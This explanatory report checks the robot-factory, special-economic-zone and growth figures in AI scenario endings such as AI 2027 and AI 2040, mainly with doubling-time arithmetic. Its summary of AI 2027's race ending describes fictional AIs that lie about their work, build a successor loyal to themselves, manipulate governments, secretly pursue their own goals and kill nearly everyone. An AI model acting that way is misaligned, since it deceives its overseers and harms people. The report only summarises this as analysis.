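# Robot factories and special economic zones in AI scenario endings: what they claim and how to check it

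## What the endings are about and how growth is measured

A scenario forecast is a story about the future, with specific dates, that its authors make as concrete and as likely as they can. Several recent ones about artificial intelligence (AI) continue past the arrival of superintelligence, an AI system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Their endings describe the world after that point. In a number of these endings, AI runs its own physical economy. Governments set aside land and waive rules for it, robot factories build more robot factories, output doubles in a year or less, and industry then moves into space. Readers can check much of this with ordinary arithmetic, engineering and economics, however likely they think superintelligence is.

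### Who writes scenario forecasts, and why they use dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example, a story that starts in mid-2025 and splits into two endings. Most of the team works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Daniel Kokotajlo, its executive director, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and began again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

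Think tanks and governments publish AI scenarios too, but usually in sets. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* has five scenarios and ten endings, which differ in how fast AI improves and whether one actor or many control it. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* gives policymakers several futures to plan against. The Centre says it starts from a catalogue of factors that could shape the outcome, as the oil company Shell's energy scenarios also do, and aims for a diverse range. *AI 2027* instead follows the course of events its authors thought most likely, but the best single guess about a long chain of events can still be improbable. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

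The AI Futures Project also published *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It has the same year-by-year form, but the authors offer it as a recommendation and say it is not a prediction. Its figures for robots and output can be checked in the same way as a forecast's, but its politics describe what the authors want governments to do.

The main argument for giving dates and numbers is that they can turn out wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues find most claims about the future frustratingly vague, and they want critics to put their disagreements on record so that people can see years later who was right. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its own figures for 2025 with events and found that progress on the quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), an outside review, graded a 2024 essay that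 predicted human-level AI by 2027. It counted three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four still open or too early to grade.

The 65% figure affects when an ending would begin but has little to do with how fast its economy would grow. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has its special zones for AI-run industry in place around mid-2028, a little over three years later. At 65% of that pace, the zones would take about five years and arrive in spring 2030, by this report's calculation, but the doubling time inside them would stay the same. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is now the end of 2028, according to a 2026 interview summary, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

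Writing a story out in full also exposes gaps. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the drafting of its next scenario. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to an early pause in AI development in the story, then noticed that much of the technology for verifying such a deal did not yet exist, so they went back and added a crash programme to develop it. The same check works for factories. If a story has millions of robots in a given year, it has to account for the motors, copper and electricity they would need by then.

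The same essay acknowledges that a story does not show which details its authors are sure of or which ones the rest depends on, and that people tend to rate events they can picture easily as more likely. These problems are worst in the endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their forecast through 2026 as substantially better grounded than everything after it, and the robot factories come two years later.

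### Why these stories need factories

A superintelligence that existed only in data centres could plan, design, trade and persuade, but to change the physical world it would need factories, energy and machines, or people who would carry out its instructions. It would also need them to grow, since chips and power stations are physical goods and some research has to wait for laboratories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its authors call rough, adds that if this industrial expansion goes fast, the country that leads in AI and robotics could gain a decisive economic and military advantage. Many of the ways AI might overpower humanity also involve control of new physical infrastructure.

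An industrial explosion, in Forethought's sense, is the accelerating physical growth that would follow if automated industry could reproduce and improve itself. Reproduction alone would give a constant growth rate, while improvement would shorten each successive doubling. The usual way to estimate that improvement is the experience curve, the tendency of unit cost to fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Forethought expects the process to start later than the rapid improvement of AI software and to run more slowly at first, partly because a factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. The first stage would be AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work under detailed, real-time instruction from AI that monitors them through phone cameras and microphones. Robots would then replace them, and very small machines might eventually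 build even faster.

The robot economy consists of the factories, robots, mines and power plants that AI directs and that need little or no human labour. Plants that make parts for one another's machines can reproduce as a network, so individual robots need not copy themselves. Closure is the share of its own parts and materials that a self-reproducing system can make without outside supply. A young robot economy would have low closure and would buy the rest from the ordinary economy. This helps at first, but suppliers that grow by a few percent a year cannot keep supplying a customer that doubles every year. Eventually some input becomes a bottleneck, which means it limits total output because nobody can expand or replace it quickly. Economists can trace such dependence with official input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other industry.

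A special economic zone (SEZ) is an area where a government suspends or replaces some of its ordinary rules to attract or speed up industry. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China create networks of SEZs, where AI does the planning and red tape is waived. SEZs in *AI 2040* have nearly the opposite purpose, because governments confine AI-assisted growth to them so that all parties can monitor it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Outside fiction, *Establishing Special Compute Zones* proposes that the US federal government set up regions for AI computing clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

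### Robots, capital and GDP

"The robot economy doubles every year" can refer to the number of robots, the capital stock or gross domestic product (GDP), which can grow at very different rates.

Robots are the easiest of the three to count, but perhaps also the easiest to misread. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months, and 570,000 robotic arms, with production doubling every eight years. Humanoid production is growing from a very small base, and Epoch AI warns against relying on its fast growth rate. These figures also measure yearly production, which can grow at a different rate from the total number of robots. If factories started from nothing and made a constant million robots a month, the total would double in the second year, then grow by half in the third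 and by a third in the fourth.

Capital is the stock of factories, machines, buildings and infrastructure. How fast it can grow depends on its payback time, which is how long a piece of capital must run to produce enough to replace itself and the inputs it uses. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. The number of human workers grows far more slowly, and capital is of little use without workers, so economies today have to grow mainly through innovation. Machines that could replace almost all workers would remove that limit. Output would then grow in proportion to capital, so both would double in the same time. Economists call this an AK model, because output equals a constant, A, times capital, K.

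Short of that case, robot production and GDP grow at different rates. GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year, including haircuts and hospital care. In *AI 2040*, governments cap the production of robots and computing power at fourfold growth a year, while US output grows by a bit over 80% a year, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Three years at those rates would multiply robot production by 64 and output by less than 6 (this report's calculation). Output grows more slowly because robots are only one input among many, and each additional robot is likely to be worth less than the last.

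Growth inside the zones is also different from growth of the world economy. If the zones start with 1% of world output and double their output every year, while output elsewhere grows by 3.5% a year, world output rises by only 4.5% in the first year. That is about the growth rate of a good ordinary year. The zones would need seven years to match the output of the rest of the world (this report's calculations).

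### Doubling times and growth rates

If a quantity doubles every T years, its doubling time is T and it grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year. A doubling time of 20 years gives a yearly factor of 2^(1/20), or about 1.035, which is growth of about 3.5% a year. A doubling time of one year gives a factor of 2, or 100% growth, and half a year gives a factor of 4, or 300%. The doubling time for a yearly growth rate g is T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g). The familiar shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate works at ordinary rates but not at rates this high. For growth of 100% a year, it gives 0.7 years instead of one.

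*AI 2027* states its speed-up in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In the story, economic growth accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that if the economy now doubles every twenty years, growth one order of magnitude faster would double it in two years, and growth two orders faster would double it in 0.2 years. An acceleration of 1.5 orders therefore divides the doubling time by 10^1.5, or about 32, which shortens it from twenty years to 0.63 years, roughly 7.6 months. By the end of the acceleration the economy triples every year, since 2^(1/0.63) is almost exactly 3 (worked out here).

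Readers can easily multiply the yearly percentage by mistake, which gives 3.5% times 32, or about 112% a year, a doubling every eleven months. After five years, the economy would be 240 times its starting size on the correct reading and little more than 40 times on the mistaken one. The phrase "orders of magnitude" is also easy to misuse. A reader of the *AI 2040* announcement noticed a footnote saying that world GDP grew "roughly 200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s, which would be a factor of one followed by 200 zeros. The intended figure was presumably a factor of 200, which is 2.3 orders of magnitude, or about 70% a year for ten years.

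The world economy has never come near such rates. *Eureka all day long* (The Economist, 2025) puts average world growth at 0.1% a year over the seventeen centuries before 1700, 0.5% between 1700 and 1820, 1.9% by the end of the nineteenth century and 2.8% in the twentieth, when output doubled every 25 years. *AI 2027* puts the modern doubling time at about twenty years, and notes that fast-developing countries such as China have sometimes doubled their economies in less than ten, or growth above 7% a year. Hanson uses fifteen years for the industrial era. A forecast of growth "32 times faster" therefore implies a doubling time of 9.5 months from a baseline of 25 years, but 5.7 months from one of fifteen.

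Past accelerations in growth lend support to the faster endings. Hanson divides human history into foraging, farming and industry, with doubling times of about a quarter of a million years, a thousand years and fifteen years. Dividing these gives speedups of roughly 250 and 67, both larger than the factor of 32 in *AI 2027*. Hanson writes that if the pattern held, the next mode would arrive within roughly the next century and bring a doubling every month or faster. Two jumps are thin evidence for a third, though. They make it hard to rule out a large acceleration on principle, but they don't help show that one would happen in 2028.

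Economists who study AI generally work with smaller numbers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) concluded that AI could plausibly bring "explosive growth", at least 30% a year or about ten times today's rate, if it could broadly substitute for human labour. Growth in *AI 2027* ends up far above that threshold. The most extreme case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, has GDP 32% higher by 2030, a gain that an economy tripling every year would make in about three months.

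The table converts the rates in this comparison.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Where the figure comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% | World economy, twentieth-century average |
| 20 years | 3.5% | Starting point in *AI 2027* |
| 10 years | 7.2% | China at its fastest did better than this |
| 2.6 years | 30% | Threshold for explosive growth |
| 14 months | 80% | US output in *AI 2040* |
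| 1 year | 100% | An economy that copies itself yearly |
| 7.6 months | 200% | *AI 2027* after its speed-up |
| 1 month | A factor of 4,096 | Hanson's possible next growth mode |

The checks first cover what *AI 2027* claims about factories, zones and output, how other scenarios compare, and whether converted car plants could build the first year's robots. They then cover the doubling time and how far it could shrink, energy and raw materials, and bottlenecks. Finally, they cover the zones, the military case for them, and the move into space.

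## Listing the factory, zone and output claims in AI 2027

The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same story up to October 2027. By then OpenBrain, a fictional American company, relies on an AI called Agent-4 for most of its research, and its safety staff have evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. A committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using it. The vote is 6–4 in both endings, in favor of continuing in the race ending and of slowing down to reassess in the slowdown ending. Both endings have special economic zones and robot factories within nine months of the vote.

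A reader first has to break the story into separate claims and list each one with its quantity, date, place and any conditions. It also helps to note whether the number is in the main text, in a footnote or appendix, or missing. Footnotes matter more than usual in *AI 2027* because several of them change what a number in the text means. A passage that describes a scene without giving a number may still be worth checking, but the reader has to supply the quantity and should say so.

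### The race ending

In AI 2027, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 rather than the company. By mid-2028, Agent-5 is far better than the best humans in every field. It convinces the US military that China is using its own AI to build terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same case about the US in Beijing. Both governments create networks of special economic zones to speed up their military buildup. In these zones, AI acts as central planner and the governments waive red tape.

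In AI 2027, Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move to the special economic zones for very high pay. Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of how to build each factory. Some of the new capacity makes consumer goods or weapons, but most of it builds more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million new robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the zone economy would double in about a year if it were self-sufficient, and that trade with the human economy makes it double faster.

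In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms buildup and hand control to a jointly designed AI, which secretly serves the goals of the AIs it replaces. The zones no longer have a military purpose, but the factories keep growing. By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded, and new ones open easily around the world because the early investors are now trillionaires. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the old zones, the new zones and large parts of the ocean. It spreads over prairies and icecaps for about three months, and in mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone. By 2035 trillions of tons of planetary material orbit the Sun as rings of satellites.

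### The slowdown ending

In this ending, OpenBrain first limits how copies of Agent-4 can communicate, and shuts it down only after researchers catch it lying about its work. The company then builds a new series of AIs, starting with one whose reasoning researchers can read. An Oversight Committee of technology executives and government officials, including the President, controls the new AIs. In February 2028, the United States and China both announce special economic zones. OpenBrain starts buying car plants and converting them into robot factories, and production should reach a million robots a month by mid-2028.

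In AI 2027, the zones are running by May. AIs phone every supplier to keep track of parts, and they watch every factory worker through cameras and give step-by-step instructions for fitting the machinery. The new robots are at least as dexterous as people in most kinds of movement. The Pentagon gets priority, but most of the robots go to factories and construction sites. A treaty in July eases the arms race, and the number of robots and factories keeps growing exponentially. In 2029, robots are commonplace, and fusion power, quantum computers and a flying car arrive. Around 2030, rockets start launching and people begin to settle the solar system.

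The two endings of AI 2027 differ mainly in who is in charge. In the race ending, AIs with their own goals run the economy and humans only appear to govern. In the slowdown ending, the American AI follows orders, but which humans give them remains open. The factories are much the same in both endings, with special economic zones, waived rules, human workers instructed by AI, and an output of a million robots a month.

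AI 2027 has the factories sooner in its slowdown ending than in its race ending. The zones come some months earlier and the million-a-month figure about half a year earlier, although that figure is a projection made in February 2028 and AI 2027 never reports that production reached it. In the slowdown ending, the zones come two months before the AI that the scenario calls superintelligence, which arrives in April, while in the race ending they come about half a year after it.

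Both endings refer readers to the same explanation of how fast a robot economy could double. A mistake in that explanation would affect both endings, so their agreement is not extra evidence for the factory claims.

| Date in the story | Ending | Claim | Where the number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2028 | Slowdown | US and China announce zones for a robot economy | No number |
| February 2028 | Slowdown | Converting a tenth of US car plants might give 100,000 robots a month | Text |
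| May 2028 | Slowdown | Zones are running; robots match human dexterity in most movements; Pentagon has first priority | No number |
| Mid-2028 | Slowdown | A million units a month (projected) | Text; a footnote defines "units" |
| Around mid-2028 | Race | US and China create zones to speed a military buildup | No number |
| 2028 | Both | Factories convert about five times as fast as in the Second World War | Appendix |
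| End of 2028 | Race | A million new robots a month | Text |
| End of 2028 | Race | Zone economy would double in about a year without trade, and faster with it | Text; a footnote explains the trade effect |
| Over "a few years" | Both | Economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude | Appendix |
| 2029 | Slowdown | Robots commonplace; fusion power and a flying car | No number |
| Late 2029 | Race | Zones overcrowded; new ones open worldwide | No number |
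| Early 2030 | Race | Zones and large parts of the ocean full | No number |
| Around 2030 | Slowdown | Rockets launch; people start to settle the solar system | No number |
| By 2035 | Race | Trillions of tons of material in space | Text, to within a factor of a thousand |

Almost all the checkable claims about the years after 2028 come from the race ending. The slowdown ending has no industrial figures for its last two years.

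### What the numbers refer to

AI 2027 explains in a footnote to the slowdown ending that its figure of a million robots a month counts all the new kinds of robot, not just humanoids. The total includes autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. In another note, it adds that many of the robots don't move around and are closer to new machine tools.

How hard the claim is to meet depends heavily on what counts as a robot. A million robots a month is 12 million a year. That is 750 times the number of humanoids that Epoch AI estimates manufacturers made in 2025, but only about 20 times the number of humanoids and robotic arms together (this report's calculations). US plants already build about a million cars a month, so counting self-driving cars would change the comparison again. AI 2027 does not limit its claim to humanoids, so counting only humanoids sets a harder test than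 the claim requires.

AI 2027 is clearer about how many robots are made than about where. In the race ending, the million robots could come from both countries' zones combined. In the slowdown ending, the figure directly follows an account of OpenBrain buying American car plants, so it could be for the United States alone. The text doesn't resolve this, so a checker should state which reading they use.

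The doubling time of "about a year" applies to a zone economy that makes everything for itself, which the zones in the story do not do. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect trade to help enormously at first, partly because the robot economy can dismantle what humans have already built, and to matter less as the zones grow. It would therefore be wrong to extend the fast early rate through the 2030s.

The appendix figure of 1.5 orders of magnitude implies a doubling time of about 7.6 months (see the previous section). This fits the text if trade cuts the one-year doubling time by a little over a third. It fits less well if "economic growth" means growth of the whole economy, because the zones would then have to double even faster while they were a small part of the total.

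AI 2027's growth figures can be used to check its claim that the robot economy fills large parts of the ocean by March 2030. At the end of 2028, the original zones can still hold the robot economy. Over the next fifteen months, at the appendix's doubling time of 7.6 months, it would grow to about four times that size (this report's calculation). That growth could fill the original zones and many new ones, but it is hard to see how it would also fill large parts of the ocean, which covers some 360 million square kilometres. Either growth by 2030 is much faster than the appendix figure, or the story mentions the ocean for effect.

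### How sure the authors were

*AI 2027* supports its claims about factories with less research than its claims about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* credits the scenario's supplements with making it more than a "cool story". The supplements it lists cover computing power, timelines, the speed of AI takeoff, AI goals and security, but not robots or manufacturing. For the robot economy, *AI 2027* offers a short appendix and refers readers to a few pages by Forethought that the scenario's authors say they basically agree with.

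AI 2027 acknowledges that its estimates are rough. It calls the fivefold speed-up over wartime conversion a reasonable guess, but a "very uncertain" one. It compares estimating the growth of a robot economy in general to asking the inventors of the steam engine how long a modern car factory would take to produce its own weight in cars.

The dates of the zones also depend on how fast AI improves in 2027. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks within that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe this pace as roughly their median guess, and think progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. At the slow end, this step would take five years instead of one, pushing the race ending's zones back to about mid-2032 (this report's calculation).

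The two endings also differ in their standing as forecasts. The race ending in AI 2027 describes what seemed most plausible to its authors. The slowdown ending starts from the same branching point but forecasts how things might go given a good outcome, based on what the authors thought would most likely leave humans in control. They think it makes optimistic assumptions about the technical side of controlling AI.

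The appendix to AI 2027 illustrates fast growth with a car factory that produces its own weight in cars in under a year, and an engineered alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. AI 2027 introduces the alga with "it's possible that, eventually", as an example of how far growth might go, and not as a forecast. The alga's doubling time is about 460 times shorter than the 7.6 months that the story implies (worked out here). Showing that such an alga is impossible therefore would not refute the ending, and the example should not be cited as a prediction.

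Jokes and vivid details, such as the flying car, are also poor candidates for a list of predictions. In the story, the car belongs to the investor Peter Thiel, and the line is a joke about how long he has waited for one. Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material in a more engaging style, and the team credits him with the fun parts. The Dow Jones index passing one million in 2029 is a poor candidate too. It is a number, but it measures share prices, not output.

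### How the authors have moved their dates

In the forum discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a member of the AI 2027 team wrote that the scenario was faster than the team's median forecasts, the dates by which they thought an event had an even chance of happening. Readers often mistake the story's dates for these medians. The team member wrote that the scenario was close to most of their modes, or single most likely dates, which were mostly around 2027 to 2028. A commenter objected that even calling it close to the modes may be too generous, because the team built the story by repeatedly choosing the likeliest next step, and steps can overrun by much more than they can finish early.

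Suppose, for example, that three steps follow one another, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. A writer who picks the most likely length for each step gets a three-year story, which has only a 22% chance of happening. The most likely total is five years, at 43% (this report's figures). Robot factories come near the end of a long chain of such steps.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since April 2025, first to later dates and then to earlier ones. In February 2026 it calculated that, at 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It later raised its estimate of the pace to about 75%. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would give up all its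 human programmers to keep.

*AI 2040* followed in July. The AI Futures Project says that in this plan, superintelligence would have come in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments had not stepped in. Co-author Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread AI development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

In August, the team's members gave different median dates for the Automated Coder (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*): November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, who left a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. They now put the real pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. At that pace, the zones that the scenario places in mid-2028 would appear between about November 2028 and November 2029 (this report's calculation), earlier than the spring 2030 date based on the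 65% figure.

By November the forecasts had changed again. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect an AI in 2027 that outperforms the best human AI researchers, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts replace both the 2030 date in *AI 2040* and the end-of-2028 median Kokotajlo gave in an earlier interview.

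Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of the METR evidence but thinks AI 2027 infers too much from it. The evidence concerns the automation of AI research, while the step from there to superintelligence may depend on collecting data in other fields, which could be slow. This objection is stronger for factories, because even in the slowdown ending, the AIs that design robots still need real-world experiments, though fewer than human engineers would.

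None of these updates includes new dates for zones or robots, so readers have to estimate them from the original intervals. In the race ending, production reaches a million robots a month about a year after AI surpasses humans at everything, at the end of 2027. By this report's calculations, if superintelligence came in 2030, production would reach that level in 2031. If it came at the end of 2027, which is still a real possibility in the November forecasts, the date would remain late 2028. Both dates depend on the factories being built within a year.

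## Comparing the claims with other published scenarios

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) cites published forecasts that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. If growth would otherwise be 2% a year, output after ten years would be 1% higher than without AI at the low end and 13 times as large at the high end (this report's calculations). *AI 2027* is near or beyond the top of that range, and comparing it with other texts helps to show which assumptions put it there. For each text, a reader can ask what gets built, how fast, who permits it and what slows it down.

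Four texts are useful for comparison. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the possible benefits of advanced AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) and its risks in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). In the plan *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

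The texts don't all make the same kind of claim. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, although the AI Futures Project regards its description of the plan's effects as a prediction. The texts also differ in how detailed they are. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2040*, notes in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) that rival proposals, including Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, are more abstract. *Situational Awareness* covers the whole robot economy in a few paragraphs.

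### What gets built

Aschenbrenner expects hundreds of millions of human-level AIs to first automate AI research, fitting a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. The resulting superintelligence would then solve robotics, which he considers mainly a machine learning problem, not a hardware one. Factories would go from being run by humans to using human workers directed by AI, and soon afterwards to using only robots. He asks readers to picture self-replicating robot factories quickly covering the Nevada desert. *AI 2027*, published ten months later, has the same stages.

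Amodei's first essay has no robot factories. It describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The AI has no body but can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The essay covers health, neuroscience, poverty, government and work. Amodei also says he wanted to avoid the science-fiction tone of much writing about AI, so the lack of factories doesn't show that he thinks them impossible. *The Adolescence of Technology* does discuss robots. In it, he doubts that moving to physical jobs would protect displaced office workers for long, because machines already do much physical work and powerful AI would speed up robot development and then control the robots.

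In *AI 2040*, AI and robots produce nearly everything cheaply, and people move into apartment buildings that robots built within the last few years. The AI behind this boom beats top human experts but is not superintelligent, because the plan pauses development at that level in the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. These systems are cheaper and faster than people, and their number doubles once or twice a year.

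### How fast the economy grows

People often quote only half of Aschenbrenner's sentence about growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) cite his statement that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond", but leave out the words that follow in his essay, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". After five years, an economy growing by 30% a year would be 3.7 times its starting size, while one doubling twice a year would be 1,024 times as large as when it started.

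His Nevada example fits the word "quickly" only at the faster growth rate of two doublings a year. Nevada covers about 286,000 square kilometres. If the first automated factories covered ten square kilometres, they would need just under 15 doublings to fill the state. This would take a little over seven years at the faster rate, but 39 years at 30% annual growth (this report's calculations).

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* gives lower figures, describing growth of 20% a year in developing countries, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He calls this a dream scenario and doesn't expect it by default. He says it would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. That timeline is optimistic even at 20% growth. If the population grew by 2.5% a year, income per person would rise less than fivefold in ten years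 (this report's calculation), while China's is roughly five to eight times the region's, depending on how one compares prices.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible, and says he suggested this in his earlier essay. In that essay, however, 20% was a goal for poor countries, which can grow quickly by adopting technology that already exists elsewhere. Moll and Imas cite a narrower range of 10–15% from his February 2026 interview with the *New York Times*. Any of these rates would be extraordinary for a rich country, but even at 20% an economy takes 3.8 years to double.

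Summaries of the *AI 2040* plan word its growth figures differently. Rodriguez and Cox introduce the plan as a slowdown with "economic growth roughly doubling every year", which literally means that the growth rate doubles each year. Their more detailed summary gives GDP growth of about 85% by 2032–33 and a limit of one doubling a year. At 85% growth, an economy doubles in about thirteen and a half months, so "roughly doubling every year" fairly describes the size of the economy in those years.

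Yearly doubling is too high as an average for the decade. Ten yearly doublings would multiply output by 1,024, but a footnote in *AI 2040* has world GDP growing about 200-fold during the 2030s. The other figures are consistent with this footnote if growth takes a few years to build up. Seven years at 85% would multiply output by 74, which leaves a factor of 2.7 for the first three years, or about 39% a year. These are this report's calculations, and they treat US and world growth as the same.

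Rodriguez and Cox also give two dates for when only 8% of Americans are in paid work, the mid-2030s in their introduction and 2036–37 in their summary. The scenario's employment rate is 62% in 2027, so about seven in every eight jobs would disappear within ten years.

Most people then live on a citizen's dividend, a payment to everyone from the proceeds of AI. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says on Astral Codex Ten that the dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. That increase is harder to reconcile with the growth figures. Paying $1.6 million a year to some 340 million Americans would cost about $540 trillion, or 17 to 18 times current US GDP. An economy growing by 80% a year would need almost five years to reach that size. If such growth began in 2030, the dividend would take up nearly all US output in 2035 (this report's calculations).

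The amounts are adjusted for extreme deflation, which may explain part of the mismatch. When robots make some goods almost free while others stay scarce, measured economic growth depends heavily on which goods the price index includes. A scenario ending should therefore include physical quantities, such as homes or tonnes of steel, alongside any dollar figures.

### What more intelligence cannot speed up

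Amodei gives lower growth figures and says explicitly what would hold AI back. He asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. He writes that an air force needs both planes and pilots, and that more pilots help little once it has run out of planes. He then lists five things that could limit progress once intelligence is plentiful.

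The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments have to run in sequence because each depends on the last result. A large project may therefore have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can shorten. The same would apply to a factory, where concrete has to cure and engineers have to run a new production line before they can find its faults.

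Another limit is the need for data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a larger accelerator built sooner. A robot designer would have the same problem with a new gearbox, because someone has to run it for a long time to learn how it wears out.

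Amodei uses "intrinsic complexity" to mean that some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. In his example, the three-body problem, even a very powerful AI could predict the motion of three objects that attract one another by gravity only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. He applies the idea to economies too, and is somewhat sceptical that an AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the difficulty of planning a whole economy from the centre. Even if it could, he thinks governments should not hand economic policy to it. The AI planners in *AI 2027* would have an easier task, because expanding a zone that mostly makes machines for its own growth is a much simpler goal than serving millions of consumers in a national economy.

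Constraints from humans include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei's examples are nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, which work well but have had much less effect than they could have, because of regulation or misplaced fear. Physical laws are last on his list. For instance, nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

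Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first, but he expects AI to find ways around many of them over time. For example, it might replace some animal experiments with tests on cells, or help create new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy for clinical trials. Such a jurisdiction would be close to a special economic zone for medicine. But waiving rules in a zone eases only the human constraints, not physical ones such as the time concrete takes to cure.

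Amodei works this out in most detail for biology. He predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". The AI would do a biologist's whole job, from choosing experiments to inventing new methods, and would direct people or laboratory robots to run the experiments. Amodei argues that a few discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, and that talented people could often have made them earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 more years to realise that it could be used to edit genes.

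The prediction amounts to a tenfold speed-up from AI that thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as people and runs as millions of copies. Progress speeds up less than thinking does because experiments and trials take time. If 10% of a project's time is spent waiting for physical processes that AI cannot shorten, even instant thinking would make the project at most ten times faster, and at 30% the limit would be 3.3 times. Amodei notes that clinical trials can go much faster when a treatment plainly works, as with the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators authorised within about nine months.

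Aschenbrenner accepts some of the same limits, but in his account they slow the start, while for Amodei they can slow every round of experiments. In a footnote on robots, Aschenbrenner allows for a few years of delay while AI solves the remaining software problems, tests robots in the physical world and builds the first production lines. After that, he expects robots to build the factories.

An obstacle that slows every doubling can limit growth far more than one that only delays the start. In this report's example, a robot economy that waits three years and then doubles every six months has doubled 14 times after ten years and is more than 16,000 times its starting size. Another starts at once, but construction and testing make each doubling take at least two years. After ten years it has doubled at most five times and is at most 32 times its starting size. A reader should therefore ask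 whether each obstacle in a scenario occurs once or in every cycle.

In *AI 2040*, governments impose the main limit on growth. They hold growth to one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade system for computing power, which gives countries limited, tradable allowances. They also limit robot production. According to the footnote with the 200-fold figure, world GDP would grow more without these restrictions. The AI Futures Project evidently expects materials, construction and experiments to permit faster growth than the plan allows, even if AI is not superintelligent.

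### Who has to agree

Aschenbrenner thinks regulation may require lawyers and doctors to be human, and he expects people to obstruct the expansion of robot factories. He writes that such friction would slow growth in overall GDP statistics, but that an industrial explosion would still follow wherever people removed the barriers. His example is military production, where competition might force governments to act. He also complains that permits and environmental reviews stretch power projects from a few years to a decade or more, and calls for broad deregulation. He therefore treats getting permission as a serious obstacle, but assumes the stakes will persuade governments to remove it.

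Amodei argues that legal and social limits would partly remain even if AI worked perfectly, because an AI with good values would not break laws or harm people to get around them. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs manipulate both governments into creating the zones, so their factories can expand in ways that a well-behaved AI's might not. An ending with trustworthy AI therefore needs a reason for voters and officials to agree to such rapid construction.

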